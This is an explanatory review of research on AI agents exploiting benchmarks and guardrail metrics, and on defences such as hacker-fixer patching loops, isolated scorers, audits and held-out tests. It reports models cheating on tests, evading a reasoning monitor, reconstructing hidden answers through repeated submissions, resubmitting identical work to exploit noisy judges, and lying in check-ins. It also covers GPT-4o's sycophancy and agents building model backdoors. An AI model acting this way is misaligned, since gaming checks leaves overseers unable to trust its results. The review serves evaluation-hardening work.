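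Stronger penalties did little to stop the model from finding loopholes. When the researchers multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. They also added a KL penalty to limit how much the model changed overall. On three of the rule systems, the model found 67–73% of the known loopholes with this penalty and 70% without it.

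The researchers then extended the training from 10 to 100 iterations on five of the historical systems.

| Rule system | Distinct loopholes found | Patches at the end | Iteration with the highest score | Strategies that passed at the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |
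| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |

Because loopholes kept accumulating, the paper concludes that the contest between exploits and patches is persistent. The table can also be read more hopefully. For airline tickets and credit cards, the highest score came at the very start, and the model then found dozens of loopholes but never a more profitable strategy. By the last iteration, no strategy passed in four of the five systems. This last result is weak evidence, however, because a 17% pass rate is just one strategy in six. Even if 39% of strategies could still pass, all six in a batch would fail about 5% of the time.

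Exploits also sometimes survived the patches even when scores fell. For drug patents and credit cards, later strategies often kept the same underlying scheme and reworded it to fit the new rules. Many patches had banned a visible way of earning points without changing the mechanism behind it. Suppose a city pays an office for every complaint it resolves, and the office starts filing complaints against itself. The city could remove the scheme by paying only for complaints that residents file, whereas a limit of ten complaints a day would only make it smaller.

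The paper measures in two ways how hard loopholes are to close. First, a judge model estimated the fewest independent rule changes needed to close each loophole on its own. Loopholes found through training needed about as many changes as those from an evolutionary search, which combined and mutated strategies without training. The researchers then pooled the strategies from all methods and, for five rounds, closed the most common loophole among the surviving strategies. The strategies from training lasted markedly longer. Many of the evolutionary strategies had looked independent but failed together as the shared patches accumulated. One good patch can thus remove many exploits, but training against patches tends to leave the ones that don't share a weakness.

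AI models played every part in SocioHack, including the legislature. Nothing in the loop tested whether a new rule removed the mechanism behind the exploit, or whether it also blocked honest strategies. Human lawmakers might write better patches, but they also take a long time. The model's first patch for drug patents matched a reform the US Congress enacted in 2003, and the next ones resembled a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later patches resembled bills that Congress still hadn't passed in 2026.

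### Hardening that held up against new attacks

Other experiments tested each patch before accepting it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass a benchmark's test without doing the task, a fixer changes the test to block the exploit, and a solver then attempts the task honestly. The change is kept only if the solver still passes. The loop stops after the hacker fails three times in a row or after a set number of rounds. The hacker can read the test's code, which partly makes up for being weaker than the models that may attack the test later. Fixers working on different tasks can also share patches.

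The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the results with stronger models. For KernelBench they evaluated one task, which shares its test code with the other tasks at its level. They also used 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line jobs.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Source of the exploits | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public reports | 62% | 0% |
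| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attacker's own ideas | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacker's own ideas | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public reports | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attacker's own ideas | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench results are the best evidence that a list of patches can block attacks its authors never saw, but they don't show what would happen if the attackers could adapt. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the test, so the attackers never learned which attempts had failed. An agent searching for safety methods gets a score after every submission and can use it to revise the next one.

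Outside attacks on KernelBench stopped working by iteration 8, but the loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after iteration 14. In a weaker version of the loop, the hacker couldn't read the code and the fixers didn't share patches. That hacker stopped searching early, and the test counted as robust after two rounds. Yet 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts at publicly reported exploits still succeeded, and Claude Opus 4.7 did as well as it had before any patching. A search may therefore stop finding exploits because it is weak.

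The fixer could also block honest solutions. To save money on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard method of compiling a custom kernel, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. The final test stopped every attack but also rejected every honest submission. This is equivalent to a model that refuses everything, and the reference solution was too narrow a guardrail to prevent it. After seeing an honest kernel that had failed, the fixer made one more repair, which let through 98% of Gemini's honest submissions and 92% of Claude's while still blocking every attack. On Terminal Bench, where a real solver checked each patch, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%.

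*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that reduced this side effect. The method first moves the scoring into a separate sandbox, which receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce. The loop then begins, and every patch has to accept a collection of known honest solutions and a fresh one. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the honest success rate stayed within about two percentage points of its original level.

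| Attacker | Success without seeing the test's code, before and after | Success with the code, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

Repeated patching worked better than one large repair. For the single repair, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks and then fixed the test once, with checks to protect honest solutions. Claude Opus 5, when it could read the test's code, still exploited the repaired test 83% of the time, compared with 63% after the full loop of repeated patching. The rate under repeated patching was still falling at the last measurement, so more rounds would probably have helped. But attackers who could read the test were still far from running out of exploits.

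If most exploits belong to a few types, designers could prevent many of them before anyone attacks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews past incidents and identifies eight recurring flaws, including scoring a task in the same environment where the agent works, shipping the answers with the test, and trusting output that the agent could have altered. The researchers built BenchJack, an AI auditor that looks for these flaws, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task.

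After one round of patches, the original exploits almost never worked. But when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues continued with four well-designed benchmarks, where patching was most likely to work. Within three rounds, they cut the share from near 100% to below 10%, and to zero on two of them. Some of the other benchmarks ran the agent and the scorer in the same process, and the researchers concluded that their design had to change.

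The count of eight classes is weak evidence that the list is complete. One class is "evaluation logic gaps", which could cover almost any mistake, and an auditor that searches with a list of eight flaws is least likely to find a ninth. The classes are still useful, because a designer can separate the agent from the scorer without predicting what the agent would have done with access to it.

Researchers tell BenchJack and the hacker agents to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models take shortcuts when nobody asks them to and an honest solution exists. Thaman then tightened the environment by randomizing intermediate outputs, verifying each step, protecting the scoring files and restricting what the agents could read. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

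The models cheated more when honest work was harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding new opportunities to cheat, which raised the median honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and OpenAI o3's rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. A defence that works on easy tasks may therefore fail on hard ones, because models can come to prefer a shortcut when the honest route gets harder. Thaman expects hardening tasks against exploits to bring diminishing returns unless designers keep improving the defences as models improve.

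None of Thaman's models had trained in the hardened environment, where they might have learned ways around it. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that trained while its environment was being patched. They gave a small coding model some examples of hacking, then trained it for 160 steps on 256 software tasks with exploitable tests. With no defence, the model rarely cheated for the first 50 steps, but cheating rose sharply around step 72. An audit before training would have revealed little of this cheating. Over the whole run, 36.9% of the model's attempts were hacks.

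One method lets an exploit keep its reward on the step where it occurs, so the model has no immediate reason to hide it. A repair agent then patches the task for later steps. The patch takes effect only if it leaves the task's specification intact, makes the exploit fail and still accepts known good solutions. The system also copies successful patches to similar tasks. Hacks fell to 0.06% of attempts, and the trained model didn't exploit two kinds of loophole that were absent from its training.

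Lu and colleagues also tried penalizing exploits without repairing the tests. When a detector that ran the submitted code triggered the penalty, this worked nearly as well against cheating as the repairs did (0.14%), but the model learned less. It solved 38% of new tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 47% after the repairs and 22% with no defence. When the penalty came from a monitor that read the model's reasoning, the model cheated slightly more than it did with no defence. By the later part of training, that monitor caught fewer than 1% of the hacks.

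### Why some lists converge

Both SocioHack and Lu and colleagues' experiment trained a model against a growing set of patches, but only the second brought exploitation close to zero. The attacker's ability to learn therefore can't fully explain why exploitation persists. The experiments differ in several ways, including model size, but the most important difference is probably that Lu and colleagues' software tasks have a specification and known good solutions. A repair agent can rerun the exploit to check that it fails and run an honest solution to check that it passes. SocioHack's patches are sentences, and each one is next tested when the model tries to get around it.

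A patch also does more if it removes something a whole class of exploits depends on. When Zeng and colleagues moved the scoring into a separate sandbox, before any hacker had attacked, Claude Opus 5's success with publicly known exploits fell from 95% to 18%. That change blocked exploits nobody had listed. But it did almost nothing to stop attackers who could read the test's code. Claude Opus 5's success rate went from 99% to 96%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 82% to 90%. An agent that can't touch the scorer has to either hide something harmful in the files it submits or pass a test that checks too little. Exploits of the second kind are more like poor quality that goes unmeasured than like tampering, and they took many rounds to reduce.

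Lu and colleagues studied this harder problem separately. They used 32 software tasks whose scorer was already secure and whose only weakness was having just two or three test cases each. Isolating the scorer further fixed none of the tasks. They instead generated new inputs from each task's description and looked for disagreements among the model's passing solutions. Turning those disagreements into new tests cut exploitation about tenfold. This is close to finding an unmeasured dimension automatically, but it works because the tasks have correct answers, whereas two safe and useful models can answer the same question differently without either being wrong.

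An attacker's success also depends on how much it knows about the test. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, access to the test's code raised the success rate against hardened tests from around 10% to between 40% and 63%. An automated alignment researcher usually has partial knowledge. It can't read the evaluator, but it learns a little about it from every score, and this knowledge accumulates over hundreds of submissions.

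### From test code to guardrail metrics

These results are encouraging for the scoring system of a safety search. Separate evaluators, hidden labels and restricted permissions remove large classes of exploits, and repeated attacks find many of the remaining flaws. But the results don't show whether a list of guardrail metrics would eventually stop growing, because each metric represents someone's judgment of what counts as a good model.

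The closest evidence comes from rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to score open-ended answers. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary writes an answer that scores well without being good, a patch adds or changes criteria, and the adversary attacks again. After the first patch, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). It kept finding exploits, but over successive patches their average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01 on a normalized scale, much as in the example of exploits that lose 30% of their value with each patch.

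Results varied a good deal around the average. After the repairs, the honest answer scored higher than the exploit on 33% of the tasks, up from 0.1% before, but the exploit still tied or led on the other two thirds. On those tasks, a search that tries many answers and keeps the one with the highest score could still end up with an exploit. The patched rubrics were nonetheless much better than the originals, and discarding every rubric that the adversary could still beat would have removed nearly four fifths of them.

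Every patch in these experiments began with someone or something recognizing an exploit. Zhong and colleagues knew that their hacker was trying to cheat, Thaman recomputed the right answers outside the agents' reach, and the rubric study compared each exploit with an honest answer. No comparable check reveals when a safety method damages a model's Swahili. Even a known problem may be impossible to patch if the designer can't observe it. One Terminal Bench task asks an agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the container where the test runs, this looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no change to the test can distinguish an agent that overwrote the file from one that only deleted it.

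Patching a guardrail metric can also make it reject good solutions, as happened with a debugging task in Terminal Bench. The fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which stopped agents from faking success but also rejected attempts that had changed the calculation for legitimate reasons. A new safety gate could likewise reject a good but unfamiliar training method. As in the hardening loops, a designer can check for this before adopting a gate by confirming that several methods already known to be good pass it.

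Designers could also use a hacker agent, asking it to produce a model that passes every gate but that people would reject. Repeating this after each new gate would directly test whether the list of guardrails converges and whether the models that get through become less harmful over time. None of the experiments described here did this with a list of safety guardrails. It would be harder than attacking a benchmark, because somebody would have to work out what was wrong with each model that passed.

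## Whether harm that nobody measures can still be noticed

Developers can't write a guardrail metric for a harm they haven't thought of, but they might still notice it by examining the finished model with methods that weren't used in the search. One option is a *held-out benchmark*, a test whose contents and scores are kept out of the optimization. Another is an open-ended audit with newly invented scenarios.

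### Tests kept out of the search

A held-out benchmark is most useful for exposing methods that have overfit to particular tests. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests disguised as plays might comply when they are disguised as code. Such a benchmark is much less useful for finding unrelated damage, because a second jailbreak test won't show that a model has become worse at Swahili.

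Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark for each of their ten alignment failures. Each held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks in the score, but in a different subject area, format or set of scenarios. For deception, the agents optimized scores on tests of whether a model lies under pressure, so a test of whether it lies when instructed to would not have qualified. For power seeking, the researchers held out some of a benchmark's text-adventure games and used others in the score.

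The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. This is good evidence that the agents reduced the failures and did not just learn the tests. The evidence is weaker where the held-out questions resemble the test questions, since a shortcut can work on both, as Wen and colleagues found with mathematics and programming.

By design, these benchmarks provided no evidence about other kinds of harm. A designer could also hold out tests of programming, Swahili or politeness and run them only on the winning model. The search then couldn't push a quality down to a test's threshold, as it can with a gate. But if the winner fails, the designer finds out only after the whole search has run. Somebody still has to think of each quality to test, so hiding the tests doesn't make the list complete.

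### Audits that invent their own scenarios

Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source auditing tool that involves three AI models. The *auditor* receives a description of a behaviour to look for, makes up a scenario, and plays the user and any software tools. The *target* is the model under test, and the *judge* reads the conversation and rates it. An auditor with a broad enough description could, in principle, find a harm that the designer never listed.

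The audits in the main runs were narrower. For each failure, the researchers told the auditor to provoke that failure in a new scenario, and the judge rated the worst instance from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On the jailbreak scale, 1 means a clear refusal and 8 or more means concrete help with something harmful. The conversations lasted one, three or five turns. The selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost every combination of failure and conversation length, and the larger models showed similar results.

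Audits can also show that a better score reflects little improvement. For example, the unconventional sycophancy method raised the benchmark score but was barely better than the untrained model in the audit.

These audits provide little evidence about unrelated harm. The winning method for deception lowered the model's instruction-following score by about ten points. The deception audit could not have shown this drop, because the judge rated only dishonesty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure.

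A broader description might not be enough, because an auditor's findings can depend heavily on what it knows in advance. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to audit coding agents for reward hacking, here meaning improper workarounds on impossible tasks. The target models stayed the same throughout, but for one pair of auditor and target, the average rating rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of the effect remained when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract. In some pairs, giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on lowered the rating, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

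The boost from the benchmark records disappeared when Slater and colleagues described reward hacking differently, and neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance, so we can't assume the effect is the same size elsewhere. But a low rating may only mean that the auditor didn't know what to try, which is especially likely for a harm nobody has described.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes an audit. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that auditors have to build their scenarios from scratch, which can introduce inconsistencies and other signs of a test. Its method has the auditor continue a real, publicly available coding session for several turns. This makes the beginning realistic, but the auditor still invents the rest.

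### The winner and the median method

Chen and colleagues also examined whether better benchmark scores lead to better audit results. For deception and prompt injection, they ranked the methods that had passed the capability gate and improved benchmark scores. They then audited four methods from different points in each ranking, 100 times each.

| Method | Deception, audit rating | Prompt injection, audit rating |
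|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than the median method. The lowest-ranked method made the model significantly more dishonest than before training, even though its benchmark score had improved slightly. On prompt injection, the median method achieved a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 points for the winner.

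Chen and colleagues give three possible explanations:

- The benchmarks may have a ceiling, beyond which a higher score no longer corresponds to anything the audit measures.
- The best methods may already be close to the safest behaviour that such small models can reach with 30 minutes of training.
- Audit results may improve with the logarithm of the score. Going from 40% to 80% of the headroom would then help only as much as going from 10% to 20%, so steady progress would look flat near the top.

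They have not run the experiments that could separate these explanations, and the audits are imprecise. Given the published margins of error, the deception winner could be anywhere from a full point less safe than the median method to more than half a point safer. Reliably detecting a half-point difference would take about 640 audits of each method.

If the benchmarks have a ceiling, much of a long search may add risk without adding safety. The agents would keep raising the score and accepting whatever losses the gates allow, while the model became no more honest. A designer could check for this with little effort by auditing a few methods from the middle of the ranking, and could choose one of those if the winner is no safer.

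### When the audit becomes the score

In another experiment, the researchers made the audit itself the objective. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix ten alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. The researchers again used gates against over-refusal, evaluation awareness and making any of the failures worse.

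In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the headroom on the Petri audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but it is weaker evidence of safety than the audits in the main runs, where the agents optimized benchmarks and the researchers used Petri only to check the result. Claude Sonnet 5 optimized the Petri score itself here, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The winning solution may have exploited quirks of the auditor or judge, or scored well by chance. Unless Anthropic also tuned the released model on this audit, the comparison between 65% and 72% is biased in favor of the new solution.

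The two kinds of test could have swapped roles, with public benchmarks serving as the independent check, but the paper reports no such check for this run. Chen and colleagues also caution that the result covers only the ten failures and doesn't directly apply to alignment overall.

### How selection uses up a hidden test

A hidden test stops being independent once people or agents use its results to choose between methods. Because the scores are noisy, choosing the best of several finalists makes the winning score too high. If agents see the results and can try again, they can also learn about the test itself.

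In an extreme example from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, an agent reconstructed a task's hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. The scorer reported the size of the agent's error on every hidden case, so the agent could treat the errors as equations. If a guess of 0 is off by 3 and a guess of 1 is off by 2, for instance, the answer must be 3. In another task, teaching a simulated robot to walk, the judge always used the same random seed. One run scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other attempts. The benchmark's designers responded by limiting submissions, combining results before reporting them and testing on many hidden seeds.

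Agents can learn from a single overall score too, only more slowly. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, warns that using the same data to guide a search and to pick its winner inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculated how far this can go when agents receive very little feedback. After each submission, their agents learned only whether it had beaten the best so far. If the j-th improvement comes within T submissions, its measured accuracy on n test examples will, with high probability, differ from its true accuracy by at most

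√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

Here N is the number of feedback sequences that could have led to this point (the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1), and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 50 submissions and 5,000 examples, the bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 200 examples, the average benchmark size in Chen and colleagues' study, it is about 12 and 23.5 points. A small hidden test can therefore become unreliable after a few improvements.

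This is a worst case, and ordinary searches seem to do much better. Across eight datasets, Bertran and colleagues found that agents with this minimal feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, so designers can restrict feedback with little loss in performance. Serious overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize performance on it by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, these agents did more than 10% better on the validation data than on data they had never used.

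The researchers could detect these false gains by giving a fresh agent a very short description of the method and asking it to reproduce the result without the validation data. This check caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It can't detect damage to a quality that the hidden test doesn't cover, because a faithful reproduction would have the same damage.

A designer can also limit in advance how often hidden data is reused. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm called Thresholdout, which computes the same metric on open and hidden data and compares the results. If the two are close, it returns the open result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, it stops answering,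 and the designer needs new hidden data.

Replacing the hidden test after every round of selection would avoid this wear, but good tests are scarce. For some failures, Chen and colleagues couldn't find a separate benchmark to hold out, so they split one in two. Audits are easier to renew because the auditor invents new scenarios each time. But the judge usually stays the same, so a method that exploits, for example, the judge's bias toward apologetic answers would keep doing well in every new scenario.

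Designers can also score each attempt on a random selection of metrics, so that no single shortcut always raises the score. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Dropout* on models trained with an AI judge that scored their answers against lists of criteria. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. A stronger judge not used in training then rated the models on other questions.

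When every training step used the full list of criteria, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions first improved and then fell 21.5 points from its peak, according to the stronger judge. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall to 16.4 points. Random selection keeps the average rewards for the criteria in roughly the same proportions, so training still rewards every shortcut, and a quality that none of the criteria mention is still never measured.

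Selecting gates at random could even make matters worse. Suppose a designer applies a random five of 20 gates to each submission, and a harmful method would fail only one of them. The method passes 75% of the time, and an agent that can resubmit it will almost certainly succeed within a few tries. To catch it, the designer would need to apply all 20 gates to the finalists.

### What testers noticed about GPT-4o

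In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update passed the company's tests but made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had tested the model on mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm caused by malicious users. No test required for release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional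 reliance.

Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model before release, and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against favourable metrics and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was also less independent of training than it looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating as evidence of quality. Users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them, so a preference that made the model more sycophantic could also have improved its test results. As with the Petri score in the Opus 4.8 experiment, training had optimized for something very close to the measure used as a check.

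OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately might not have revealed this.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics look good and the only evidence is qualitative, and to consider a trial phase for users who want to give feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised more guardrails for honesty. But it warned that its tests would not catch everything and that it would keep learning about subtle problems from real use.

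OpenAI already knew about this risk, and one well-chosen counterweight would probably have caught the problem, which supports people who trust short lists. But OpenAI is a large company with many tests, and it still added the right one only after releasing the model, which supports people who doubt such lists. Foreseeing a harm doesn't help if nobody tests for it or gives enough weight to other evidence of it.

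The testers' unease shows that people can notice a harm that no metric tracks, but it is one case with a known outcome. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so it isn't clear how much weight to give such impressions. Sycophancy is also easy to notice in ordinary conversation. Testers and most users would be much less likely to notice worse advice about a rare illness.

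### When the score looks fine and the work doesn't

A rising score can make people less likely to look for problems. In one of the Arcadia Impact projects mentioned earlier, a team of AI agents tried to teach a model combinations of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the project had gone well.

The researchers also used *check-ins*, in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. Another model rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched the researcher's intent. Through check-ins, the researchers found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started directly optimizing the supposedly held-out metric. A third had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping for a lucky score. The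 researchers advise against relying too heavily on check-ins because agents can lie in their answers.

In another project, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post, which AI judges scored. The researchers hoped the agents would find new evidence and improve the argument. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had learned that the judges' scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text. The post hadn't got worse, so no guardrail metric would have shown a loss, but anyone who compared the early and late versions could see that the agents had stopped doing the task.

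In the most successful project, the agents had to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and make the backdoor survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score stopped being useful. They then designed harder tests of their own and used them to find a better method. A second run went much the same way. The researchers think the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task once they could no longer raise the score. Both runs involved the same task, so this may not happen on other tasks. The researchers also still had to check the work themselves, and the agents' jargon made that harder.
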